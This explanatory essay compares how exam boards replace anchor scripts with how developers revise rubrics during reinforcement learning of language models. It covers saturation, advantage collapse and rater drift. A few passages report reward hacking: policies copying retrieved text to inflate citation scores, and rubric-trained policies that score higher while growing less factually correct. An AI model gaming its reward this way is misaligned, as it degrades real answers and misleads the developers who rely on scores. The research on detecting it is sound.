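# Replacing exemplars and rubrics when a model's outputs surpass them

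## What an anchor does and why it stops working

Suppose a school district scores essays from 1 to 6. To keep scoring consistent, it gives its graders a real essay as a sample of each score, and they score new essays by comparing them with the samples. Over ten years, teaching improves until most new essays are better than the sample marked 6, and graders give nearly everything a 6. The scores no longer separate good essays from excellent ones, and the district average stays the same even if the writing keeps improving. The district needs new samples, but once it replaces them, a 6 from this year may not mean the same thing as a 6 from last year.

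Developers of language models meet the same problem when they train a model on work that has no answer key, such as medical advice or a film script. A second model usually grades the work against a written checklist. The model being trained can outgrow that checklist within a single training run, so some developers now rewrite it during training. They then have to find out whether higher scores after a rewrite mean better work.

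### Four kinds of anchor

An *anchor* is anything in place before grading starts that gives a score its meaning. The *judge* is the person or model that applies the anchor to a piece of work.

The district's samples are *exemplars*, which are real pieces of work with agreed scores. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of American pupils, calls them anchor papers. According to *Calibration* (2008), a page of technical documentation from the US National Center for Education Statistics, these papers and a written scoring guide together exemplify the standard. After a long break, a trainer may have every scorer mark the same 10 to 20 papers to check whether their scoring has drifted from that standard. Each exemplar fixes only one point on the scale, so judges must place work that falls between points by their own sense of which exemplars it resembles.

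A *rubric* is a list of criteria, usually weighted. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, trace the idea to educational measurement. They want the criteria to be written out in plain language and organised, so that a judge can check them one at a time. Each criterion sets a requirement but doesn't measure how far a response exceeds it.

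A *reference answer* is a complete answer to one question, written by an expert or a stronger model. The judge rates a new response against it. A reference answer also fixes a single point, but only for that question, and usually near the best its author could do.

A *reward model* is trained to predict how good an output is, typically from comparisons between two outputs for the same question. It sets a fixed standard based on the preferences of whoever made the comparisons, for the kinds of output they saw. Unlike a rubric, this standard isn't written down for people to read.

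In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a rough measure of how much an anchor helps. They trained models on about 3,500 health prompts and tested them on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. When the judge rated each training response from 1 to 10 with nothing to compare it to, the trained model scored 23.9% on the test. When the judge also saw a reference answer, the model scored 31.7%. Training with rubrics that a model had written from reference answers gave 35.9%, and training with human-written rubrics gave 34.8%. Because the test is also graded with rubrics, it may favor the models trained on them. That bias doesn't affect the gain from adding a reference answer, since neither of those two runs used rubrics in training.

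### From rubric to reward to update

In reinforcement learning a model produces outputs, receives a number for each (the reward), and changes so that well-rewarded outputs become more likely. The model in training is called the *policy*, because it amounts to a rule for producing outputs. In the main experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, each prompt comes with a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. The policy writes 16 responses to the prompt, and these form a *rollout group*. A judge model then scores them. In the simplest version the judge decides for each criterion whether the response meets it, and a formula combines the verdicts:

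$$R=\frac{w_1 s_1+w_2 s_2+\dots+w_K s_K}{w_1+w_2+\dots+w_K}$$

Here $R$ is the reward for one response, $K$ is the number of criteria, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is the judge's verdict on that criterion (1 if met, 0 if not). Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards from long and short rubrics are comparable. Details vary, and *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) allows half credit, gives negative weights to bad behaviour, and divides by the positive weights alone.

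When the scores for all criteria are added into one number, a response that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost reward by meeting several easy ones (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, 2026).

The next step turns rewards into a change in the policy. Most of the work on changing rubrics uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the group's own average as the expectation. The *advantage* of response $i$ in a group of $G$ responses is

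$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. (In practice programmers add a tiny constant underneath, to avoid dividing by zero.) Training makes the responses with positive advantage more probable and those with negative advantage less probable. A cap limits the change at each step, and a penalty holds the policy near a frozen copy of itself. The frozen copy restrains the policy but gives no score its meaning, so it does not count as an anchor.

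In an invented example, a group of four responses to a medical question is scored on four criteria, using Gunjal and colleagues' weights for essential (1.0), important (0.7) and optional (0.3) items.

| Response | Names the diagnosis (1.0) | Lists emergency signs (1.0) | Covers drug interactions (0.7) | Uses plain language (0.3) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.25 |
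| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | +0.67 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 | −1.25 |

All four responses name the diagnosis. That criterion adds a third of a point to every reward and to their average, so subtracting the average removes it. The advantages would be the same if all four had missed the diagnosis. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, call a criterion *saturated* when every sampled output gets full credit on it. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) gives a way to count the distinct rewards lost to saturation. Four yes-or-no criteria allow up to sixteen different rewards, provided no two weighted sums coincide, and each saturated criterion halves that number. Once all four are saturated, the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the prompt gives the policy no training signal. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of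 Policy and Rubric*, call this advantage collapse.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage in GRPO depends entirely on how a response compares with the others for the same prompt, so the overall level of the scores has no effect. A group averaging 0.3 and a group averaging 0.9 produce identical updates if their scores are equally far apart.

### How a fixed anchor gives out

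An anchor is informative only over a certain range of quality. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a *static rubric*, one that stays unchanged through training, can fail at both ends of that range. Early in training, it can be so strict that every response scores low. Later, more and more responses meet every criterion, and their scores no longer reflect the differences between them.

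Saturation is easy to notice, but a rubric can also keep producing varied scores while checking for mistakes the system no longer makes. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) reports an experiment on improving an agent's harness, meaning the instructions and code around a model. One version used a rubric that changed with the agent, and the other used a fixed rubric. The fixed rubric covered fewer and fewer of the agent's current failures. In later rounds, performance on unseen tasks fell further behind, but scores on the tasks used for improvement could still go up, so those scores alone would have shown little sign of a problem.

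Most reward models give scores with no upper limit, so a better output can always receive a higher score. But their rankings become unreliable when the policy produces outputs unlike those in the comparisons they were trained on. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a consistent 2023 result from Gao and colleagues, who found that optimising against a learned reward model past a certain point lowers the score from a separate "gold" reward model, which stands in for the true objective. *DeepSeekMath* also warns that an old reward model may not be good enough to supervise the current policy.

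Reference answers probably fail in a simpler way. If a response is better than the reference, it may lose marks for being different unless the judge can recognise the improvement unaided, in which case the reference is hardly necessary.

There is also a theoretical result, though I would not lean on it much in practice.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Gupta and colleagues that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some true reward that has zero correlation with those criteria. The proof does not show that anybody's actual idea of good work matches such a reward.

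### The same standard or a higher one

"Updating" an anchor can mean either of two things. A *like-for-like replacement* keeps the standard the same. If the district's sample 6 leaks onto the internet, for example, the district can replace it with another essay that its graders would have scored 6 against the old set, and every pupil's score stays the same. Examination boards have procedures for holding a standard steady in this way. *Raising the standard* means choosing a more demanding anchor, so the same work scores lower. If the district labels one of this year's best essays a 6, for instance, last year's 6 might become a 4.

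Adding detail to a rubric can easily raise its standard by accident. Response A in the table meets all four criteria and scores 1.00. If the rubric gains a fifth criterion with a weight of 1.0, which A fails, the same response scores 3.0 out of 4.0, or 0.75. The district can make a less disruptive change by keeping its six samples and adding a 7 on top, which doesn't affect scores of 1 to 5 and splits only the crowded 6s.

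Training usually needs the higher standard. If every response already meets a requirement, every response will also meet an equally easy substitute, which will cancel out in the same way. Tian and colleagues therefore replace saturated criteria with checks for quality differences that remain among the current responses. The judge scores the same responses on the new criteria before the policy updates. GRPO compares responses only within a group, so changing the standard doesn't harm the comparison as long as the judge uses the same rubric for the whole group.

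The two acts are sometimes hard to tell apart. Shao and colleagues mention policies that copy retrieved text word for word because copying raises their citation scores. A new criterion against copying could be seen as raising the standard, because it lowers those scores, or as restoring the standard its designers had in mind, because nobody wanted the copying.

To report that its October model is better than its June model, a developer has to score both against anchors that mean the same thing. Tian and colleagues change their training rubrics but evaluate the results with twelve fixed metrics. The training reward alone could easily be misread as a measure of progress. Their revisions preserve the number of criteria and the maximum score for each, so the reward always runs from 0 to 1, and a 0.8 from before a revision looks the same as a 0.8 from after it even though the rubric has changed.

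### Drift and real quality

A fixed anchor stops being informative once the outputs surpass it, but if the anchor changes, scores alone can't show whether the outputs improved. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that when rubrics keep changing, a higher score may come from the new standard rather than a more capable model. For example, if the average reward rises from 0.7 to 0.8 after a rubric is rewritten, the policy may have improved, the new criteria may be easier, or they may reward habits the policy already had.

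*Drift* is a change in what a score rewards that does not follow a change in real quality. If the district draws its new samples from recent essays, and recent essays are long because teachers have been asking for length, graders will start to reward length whether or not it makes an essay better. Drift in the anchor differs from *reward hacking*, where the anchor can stay the same while the policy learns to score higher without doing better work. It also differs from the problem calibration papers are meant to catch, where scorers change how they apply the same anchors. All three can raise scores with no gain in quality.

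Nobody observes real quality directly. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) models it as a true reward that depends on latent criteria, some of which no one has yet written down. Researchers estimate it from other evidence, and each kind of evidence misses something. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from another model family grade the responses again, and treats that second score as "our best available estimate of true quality". This catches criteria that the training judge wrongly marked as met, but the second judge also uses a rubric, so it can't add or deduct marks for anything the rubric leaves out.

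*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared a trained policy with the model it started from. Strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. The rubric was fixed, so drift in the anchor did not cause this decline, and it was detected only by judges who were not using the rubric.

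Outside evidence is harder to get when a model writes the new anchors. Chen and colleagues describe a loop in which the model's value judgments set the standard for checking those same judgments. They think escaping it requires reference points independent of that model. Even a fixed test may not be fully independent. In *RARE*, GPT-5.4 both wrote the revised training rubrics and scored the finished scripts on the twelve metrics, so its biases could have affected both the training and the scores. Tian and colleagues also collected blind preferences from human readers, which supported the gains of their best-performing version.

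## How examination boards replace anchor scripts while holding the standard

Examination boards face a narrower version of this problem, because almost all of their work on exemplars is like-for-like replacement.

Two American organisations, the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) and ETS, publish their methods in detail. NCES runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has to report whether pupils are improving from one assessment to the next. ETS runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021) sets out ETS's recommendations for scoring written and spoken answers.

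NAEP holds its standard mostly by keeping the same exemplars. Outside the writing assessment, every question has its own scoring guide. According to NCES's *NAEP Item Scoring Process*, the guide and training papers stay with a question for as long as NAEP uses it. NAEP therefore introduces new anchor papers mainly with new questions.

### Choosing scripts and agreeing on their scores

The people who write a NAEP question also draft its scoring guide, and reviewers revise both together. NCES then tries the question on a national sample of pupils and collects about 500 responses. A standing committee of educators, subject specialists and curriculum experts checks the guide against real responses to see whether it separates levels of performance in the right places. The committee also oversees the choice of responses that illustrate each score. NCES supplies 200 sample responses per question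 for this work, and all the training sets come from these.

The rubric and the exemplars can still change to fit each other during pilot and field tests. NCES reports that trainers often refine scoring guides and anchor papers at this stage, but much less often once scores count. In mathematics and reading, the materials have to be final by the field test, which NCES runs a year before the real assessment with about 2,500 responses per question.

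McCaffrey and colleagues want exemplars to cover the range of scores and the different ways to earn each one, such as long and short answers, plain and elaborate vocabulary, or different lines of argument. If every sample 5 were long, raters could easily conclude that a 5 has to be long. The set should also include awkward cases, such as answers that wander off topic, so that raters know how to handle them.

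Several experts then agree on a *consensus score* for each exemplar, because one expert's score might reflect a personal habit that every rater trained on the exemplar would pick up. ETS recommends that boards record who the experts were and what qualified them.

### Training on the scripts and keeping them

The scored scripts go into several sets, each with its own use.

| Set | What raters do with it |
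|---|---|
| Anchor papers | Study them alongside the scoring guide as samples of each score |
| Practice papers | Score them, then discuss the results with the trainer |
| Qualifying set | Score it before starting work; on harder NAEP questions, a rater who matches fewer than 70% of the experts' scores may not score that question |
| Calibration set | All score the same few papers after a break, and the trainer reviews the differences |
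| Validity responses (ETS) | Score them among the live scripts, so that supervisors can compare the results with the consensus scores |

*Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) concludes that daily calibration may be unnecessary. In the study, 46 raters scored up to 630 essays each, and the effect of calibrating on the first day lasted through at least three days of scoring. However, all the raters were experienced, and the mix of scores didn't necessarily match what they would see in ordinary work.

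ETS similarly varies how often raters see validity responses. In one of its case studies, about one in every 20 scripts given to a stable, experienced group of raters was a validity response. In another, where scoring happened only once a year, it was one in every 10.

NCES's *Archiving Scoring Materials* describes how NAEP staff tidy the scoring guide and the anchor, practice, qualifying and calibration sets when scoring ends, then store them for the next assessment. If the question is used again, trainers start from the stored materials. When pupils give a kind of answer that nobody had seen before, staff keep the original exemplars and add a note recording how they applied the guide to it. Later trainers follow the note as precedent.

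ETS is more willing to retire an exemplar. McCaffrey and colleagues recommend regular reviews, partly because the way people answer a question can change so much that an old sample is no longer a useful guide. In one case study, staff reviewed exemplars every quarter and flagged any script on which fewer than 60% of raters gave the consensus score, or on which at least 3% of ratings were discrepant. An expert then read each flagged script, and staff replaced it if the consensus score was wrong. If the script was on the border between two scores, they sometimes kept it as a teaching example with an explanation attached. Staff did not remove a script for poor statistics alone, since raters can disagree about a script that has the right score.

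Like-for-like replacement doesn't help much when most answers have reached the top score, because it leaves them there. ETS's remedy is to review questions whose ratings vary very little and possibly drop them. Such a question resembles a saturated criterion, and a board can replace it with a harder one without changing what a 6 means on the old question.

### Rescoring old scripts

Even carefully trained raters may read the same anchor papers more strictly than their predecessors did, so a 4 may no longer mean what it used to. Testing specialists call this *rater drift*. Boards check for it with *trend scoring*, in which today's raters score a sample of old scripts and the board compares the new scores with the original ones. The scripts haven't changed, so a consistent difference must come from the scoring, and the cause could be the raters, their training or a replacement exemplar. The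 comparison can't separate these causes, but it can still show whether this year's scores mean the same as last year's.

In one ETS case study, raters rescored 2,000 responses from the previous three years every year, including at least 25 at each score. Staff mixed the old responses with current ones, and raters didn't know which were which. Staff then grouped the old responses by original score and flagged the question if any group's new average differed from that score by more than 0.25.

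NAEP raters have to pass a trend check before they score any current responses, and they have to keep passing it as scoring goes on. NCES compares how often they match the old scores with how often two raters matched each other in the earlier assessment. The two figures should be within 8% for questions with two or three score points, and within 10% for those with four to six. NAEP also watches the average. NCES's *t statistics* gives the formula for one such test:

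$$t=\frac{\bar D}{s_D/\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $\bar D$ is the average of new score minus old score, $s_D$ is the standard deviation of those differences, and $N$ is the number of scripts. If $t$ fell below −1.5 or above 1.5, raters stopped work until the trainer and supervisor had found a remedy. This limit was strict enough that, with 1,000 scripts and a standard deviation of 0.5, an average difference of 0.024 points would cross it. NCES accepted that, with many scripts, the test would stop scoring in about 15% of the cases where nothing was wrong.

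In 2020, raters for a NAEP reading assessment of nine-year-olds rescored 1,000 responses from 2012 for each of three questions. They gave the original score to 77%, 93% and 83% of the responses, according to NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*. Those percentages don't show whether the other scores were higher or lower. If the 23% on the first question all differed by one point, the average would have stayed the same if they were split evenly between higher and lower, but risen by 0.23 points if all were higher. A board therefore needs the average difference as well as the agreement rate.

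Agreement can also rise because someone has changed the standard. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes a rubric that required a thorough and accurate explanation with at least two details from the passage. The revised version asked for the required concept and two supporting details. Such changes improved agreement between raters by up to 30%, and the Center says this one did not sacrifice validity. But an answer that names the concept, gives two details and explains them badly could meet the new wording and fail the old. Rescoring old answers under the new wording would show how often that happens.

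When a trend check fails, a board can retrain the raters and have them score again, or adjust the new scores by the measured difference. The Center for Assessment points out that such an adjustment is meant only to make scores comparable, so it usually doesn't matter which group of raters was more accurate. In worse cases, the board may treat the question as a new one with no history, or drop it.

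Trend scoring can also be used to *equate* two whole versions of a test, which means converting scores on one to the scale of the other. *Comparisons Among Designs for Equating Constructed-Response Tests* (Kim, Walker and McHale, 2008) found about the same equating error whether the equating relied on rescored old answers or on two groups of test takers assumed to be equally able.

### How the choice of old scripts distorts the result

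Boards often fix in advance how many old scripts to take from each original score, which biases the comparison. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) showed in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that this can make both the agreement rate and the $t$ statistic misleading.

*Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) gives a numerical example of the mechanism. Raters score a question 0 or 1, and 80% of the original responses got a 1. On rescoring, a second rater gives a 1 to 90% of the scripts that first got a 1 and to 40% of those that first got a 0. Out of 100 scripts, 8 of the 80 ones become zeros and 8 of the 20 zeros become ones, so the average stays at 0.80.

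Suppose a board later rescores the scripts with raters who behave exactly as before, but samples the scripts in different proportions. The table shows what it would find. The last row applies the same probabilities to a sample with equal numbers of zeros and ones. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, subtracts the matches expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

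| Old scripts with a score of 1 | Old average | New average | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in the original | 0.80 | 0.80 | 84% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 87% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 81% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.65 | 75% | 0.50 |

The raters seem harsher in the second row and more lenient in the last two, though they have not changed. With 1,000 scripts, the sample in the last row gives a $t$ of about 10, far outside NAEP's old limit of 1.5. If the board adjusted its current scores by the apparent difference of 0.15, it would add an error to scores that had been fine.

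The bias can also hide a real change. Suppose raters become harsher, so that they now give a 1 to only 80% of the responses that first scored 1 and 20% of those that first scored 0. In the original proportions, the average would drop from 0.80 to 0.68. In a sample with equal numbers of each, both averages are 0.50, and the board sees no change. McClellan and colleagues recount that the 2022 study found a board could choose a sample with almost no chance of detecting a real difference.

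Sampling old scripts in their original proportions causes trouble when pupils are improving. If few responses got the top score in the earlier assessment, the sample will contain very few of them. If many more pupils now reach the top, raters will often award that score with hardly any old scripts to check it against. McClellan and colleagues give this as a reason to oversample the extreme scores.

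Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, tested a way to avoid the trade-off. They simulated 78,750 combinations of question, sample and scoring change, with 1,000 data sets for each. When scoring had not changed, the usual tests kept false alarms under control only for proportional samples. They gave far too many for samples with equal numbers at every score, and tended to give too many for samples that mixed equal and proportional selection, as NAEP's do.

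Their alternative handles each original score separately. For scripts that first got a 3, for example, it compares the new scores with the second scores that raters gave such scripts during the original assessment. It then combines the results for all the original scores. False alarms stayed at about 2% for all three kinds of sample, and the best version detected real changes 79% of the time on average. Donoghue and colleagues had earlier tried reweighting the sample to its original proportions. That corrects the expected value of each statistic, but the usual significance tests may still be unreliable.

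Comparing new scores with the original *second* scores helps avoid false signs of drift. The ETS case study also looked at each score separately, but it compared the new average with the original score itself. On a five-point scale, no script can get more than a 5, so if equally consistent raters give a 4 to 30% of the scripts that first got a 5, and a 5 to the rest, the new average is 4.7 and the question is flagged even though there has been no drift. To avoid this, a board has to score some scripts twice the first time and keep both scores. NAEP already double-scores between 5% and 25% of responses, depending on the assessment.

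### What a change of exemplars does to scores

Trend scoring can detect a change after it has happened. *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (2009) reports a more direct experiment that changed only the exemplars. Two groups of raters scored the same essays with the same rubric, one using anchor papers from a single school grade and the other using anchor papers from three grades.

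The two groups gave the essays different scores and also put them in a different order. The researchers attributed this to the anchor papers rather than to one group being stricter overall. They had to assume this because different people did the scoring in the two conditions. But strictness alone would not easily explain the change in order, because a uniformly stricter group would lower every essay's score and leave the order roughly the same.

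A change in the order of essays matters more than a change in their average score. If new exemplars lower every score by half a point, a board can add half a point back. It can't correct a change in the order this way, because some essays need to move up and others down. Similarly, a uniform shift has no effect in training with GRPO, but a change in the order can reward a response that the old anchor would have penalised. So two sets of exemplars that fit the rubric and produce the same average score may still set different standards, and a board can't assume that one is a like-for-like replacement for the other.

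When exemplars stay the same and boards monitor their raters closely, the scoring standard seems to shift only slightly. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises an analysis by three of the company's own researchers, Corey Palermo, Michael Bunch and Kirk Ridge. They followed a test used in several US states through three administrations, from 2016 to 2018, and used scripts that experts had already scored to estimate how lenient or severe the raters were.

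Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, and raters became slightly more severe on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly more severe on some traits of writing and moderately more lenient on others. When the researchers applied these changes to pupils' final scores, the cumulative effect was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points long.

That is reassuring about final scores, but less so about any single trait, because opposite movements partly cancel in a total. The Center for Assessment also notes that rater errors have little effect on the total when a test has only a few written questions. A test scored entirely against exemplars would not have that protection. The comparison with expert-scored scripts assumes that the experts' own standard did not shift. Three years is also a short time, and small changes can accumulate.

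### Small errors over many replacements

Suppose the school district from the earlier example uses a new set of samples each year for ten years, so it replaces them nine times. Each time, a panel compares candidate essays with the current samples and tries to choose essays of equal quality. The new standard typically ends up 0.1 of a band above or below the old one.

If these errors are independent, some go up and others go down, so they partly cancel. After $n$ replacements the standard has typically moved $0.1\sqrt{n}$ of a band from the original, or 0.3 of a band after nine.

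A constant bias grows faster than random error because it doesn't cancel out. A panel that has just read many strong recent essays may find the old samples a little weak and choose slightly better replacements every time. If each replacement raises the standard by 0.05 of a band, nine replacements raise it by 0.45 of a band.

| Replacements | Independent errors of 0.1 | Constant bias of 0.05 | One direct comparison with the first set |
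|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The bias is smaller than the random error at first, equals it after four replacements and then exceeds it. A shift of 0.45 is large in practice. If essays are spread evenly within each band, 45% of those above the lowest band would drop a band, even though no panel made a noticeable mistake.

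Checking each replacement against the previous one would probably not help. Even if the district measured each shift exactly and rejected any larger than 0.25 of a band (the limit in the ETS case study), all nine replacements would pass about 80% of the time with both kinds of error present.

The last column shows what happens if the district instead keeps its first samples and compares the newest set with them directly. This takes only one comparison, so the error is about 0.1 no matter how many sets came in between. The district can use the result to correct the newest set, or at least to report how far the standard has moved.

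NAEP reduces the risk of drift in its scoring standard by training raters on a returning question with that question's archived anchor papers, so each new group goes back to the same scripts. Without them, its trend scoring would be a chain of comparisons between adjacent assessments. A board that retires exemplars one at a time runs a greater risk of drift, because eventually none of the originals may be left in use. Keeping the old scripts takes few resources and also lets judges make blind comparisons of work from different decades.

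Even a direct comparison gets harder if the work has improved a great deal. When most current essays are better than the original sample 6, the panel can confirm that they are better, but it can't use the old samples to decide by how much. The district can still check the lower bands against those samples, but for the top it has to decide what a higher score should mean.

### Changing the scale on purpose

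Sometimes a board decides that the same performance should receive a different score, and says so. In 2009, NAEP started a new series of science scores instead of continuing the old one. It did the same for writing in 2011, when it first gave that assessment on computers. NCES reports no figures for agreement with earlier scoring in either case.

IQ tests do this routinely through *renorming*. An IQ score compares a person with a sample of people of the same age, and the publisher sets that sample's average to 100. Performance rose for much of the twentieth century, by roughly three points a decade in the United States, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Each time a publisher tests a new sample and sets its average back to 100, the same answers earn a lower score than they did under the old norms. Because each renorming returns the average to 100, average IQ scores alone don't show the improvement.

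The SAT, the American college admissions test, instead changed what its scores meant. Its original scale was based on students in the early 1940s, who averaged 500. By the early 1990s, a much larger and broader group of students was taking the test, and averages had fallen to the 420s in the verbal section and the 470s in mathematics. In 1995 the College Board, which owns the test, *recentered* both averages at about 500. The same verbal performance that had earned about 420 now earned about 500.

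The College Board published tables that convert old scores to new ones, so colleges could still compare applicants who tested before and after the change. Such tables work because recentering changed the numbers but not the order of performances. If a board's new exemplars change the order, as happened in the anchor paper experiment, no conversion table can recover the old scores, and the board would have to keep the scripts and score them again.

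## Deciding when a rubric or exemplar needs replacing

An examination board has months between sittings to decide whether an anchor still works, but developers training a model need signs they can compute from the scores as they come in.

### Signs that an anchor is spent

The most direct sign that a rubric needs replacing is a high share of saturated criteria, meaning criteria that every response in a group meets. *RuACT* (2026) reports this share for a small model that trained on medical questions and wrote a group of eight responses to each. Each observation covered one criterion in one group. Of 122,768 observations, 35.69% were saturated, and in another 25.19% no response met the criterion. Both kinds cancel out of the advantages, so about three-fifths of the observations had no influence on the update.

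A large share of inactive criteria doesn't prove that the policy has outgrown its rubric, because many criteria are inactive from the start. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sampled responses from two models before any rubric training and found that 17–26% of criteria were already saturated and that no response met another 20–33%. In the *RuACT* run, the two kinds together stayed near 60% throughout, which could hide a shift from unmet criteria to saturated ones. Developers therefore need to track the two kinds separately and look for a rise in saturation.

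The count also depends on group size. If the policy meets a criterion 90% of the time, the criterion will look saturated in 43% of groups of eight but only 19% of groups of sixteen.

Another sign is the *reward spread*, the standard deviation of the rewards within a group. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracks the share of groups in which this spread is practically zero. On mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, that share was 28–45%. Across 245 training runs, the share early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. The runs also differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, which could affect both the share and the accuracy, so restoring the spread might improve accuracy less than the correlation suggests.

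The spread of scores can look healthy even when only one response differs from the rest. Suppose seven responses score 1.0 and one scores 0.8. The standard deviation is 0.066, but 21 of the 28 possible pairs are tied. With this *tie rate* of 75%, the policy can learn what is wrong with the eighth response but not which of the other seven is best.

When the anchor is a single fixed answer, the natural measure is the *win rate*, the share of new outputs that the judge prefers to it. A school district could use the same measure for its sample 6. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance of the results is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the win rate.

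| Win rate | Variance | Chance that all eight responses in a group win | Win rate if the odds of winning double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.4% | 67% |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 66% | 97.4% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 92% | 99.5% |

When the policy beats the fixed answer 99% of the time, almost every group consists entirely of wins and gives no training signal. The win rate also barely measures progress at that point, since an improvement that would raise it from 50% to 67% raises it from 99% to only 99.5%. The variance in outcomes is also small at a win rate of 1% or 5%, where the fixed answer is too good for the policy rather than too weak.

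### How one new criterion takes over the update

Suppose four responses are scored on five equally weighted criteria. The table shows their scores from an early stage of training until one criterion is replaced.

| Stage | Criteria met by each response | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 2, 3, 3, 4 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| All criteria saturated | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| One criterion replaced, and two responses fail the new one | 4, 4, 5, 5 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |

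The replacement has restored a training signal, and it is a large one. The squares of the advantages add up to 4 in the last row, exactly as they did in the first, when several criteria contributed. He and colleagues give the general formula for a group of $G$ responses with reward spread $\sigma$, where $\epsilon$ is the tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i^2=G\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma+\epsilon}\right)^2$$

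When $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a reward spread of 0.01 is enough to give advantages 98% of their maximum size. The spread therefore hardly affects the size of the advantages unless the rewards are almost exactly equal.

When a new criterion is the only one with a signal, it controls the whole reward-driven update, however trivial it is. If it rewards a friendly closing line, the policy will learn to write closing lines as strongly as it once learned to name the diagnosis. Giving the criterion a low weight doesn't help, because the weight cancels. *CompoWorld* (2026) shows that the update is a weighted sum of one signal per criterion, divided by the group's standard deviation, so with only one signal the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

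*RuACT* provides evidence that a rubric can separate more pairs of responses and still give worse rewards. Its method splits each saturated criterion into finer ones, and the researchers compared the resulting scores with an independent judge's view of 2,400 responses. The original rubric separated 66% of pairs and agreed with the judge 57.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The finer criteria separated 89% of pairs and agreed with the judge 60.8% of the time. The researchers also shuffled the finer criteria so that they no longer matched the originals. The shuffled set separated 90% of pairs but agreed with the judge only 53.6% of the time, so a developer who looked only at the tie rate would have picked it.

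### Why the scores stop differing

Chen and colleagues measured lost spread while developing RACE, a method in which one model alternates between answering prompts and writing rubrics for them. They started with EvoLM, an existing method that alternates on a fixed schedule. Every 200 steps, they checked 100 prompts for groups with no spread. The share of such groups stayed at 27–32% through step 800, then reached 44% at step 1,000. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the model's average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0.

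The jump to 44% comes from a single checkpoint. Over the same 200 steps, the share of rubrics in a valid format fell from 95% to 82%, so malformed rubrics may account for some of the jump.

In RACE's own run, 24.5% of groups had no spread, and the share didn't rise over time. In 95.5% of those groups, every response scored 0.8 or above. Chen and colleagues conclude that spread almost always disappears because the policy has satisfied the rubric. But scores were high in general, with every response at 0.8 or above in 75.4% of all groups. These figures imply that 31% of high-scoring groups had no spread, compared with less than 5% of other groups. That big difference still supports their view that saturation is the main pattern.

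The share of high-scoring groups was already 74.4% around step 50 and only 75.8% by step 700. Easy criteria or a lenient judge could have produced many of those high scores from the start, so the scores don't establish that the responses were good.

Scores can lose their spread for three reasons, which call for different remedies. One is that the outputs may really meet the criteria but still differ in ways the criteria don't mention. The rubric then needs to become more demanding. *RuACT* had a separate judge score responses from 0 to 1 on each saturated criterion, and the scores differed in 71% of cases. That figure counts even tiny differences, so some of it may be noise.

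Alternatively, the outputs may have become alike. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) trained models to operate phone apps and found that, after training, groups of responses with similar rewards clustered near a perfect average reward. It suggests that such groups are especially likely once the model gives almost the same response every time. A new rubric can't help much here, and any small difference it finds will dominate the update. The developer needs more varied responses or different prompts.

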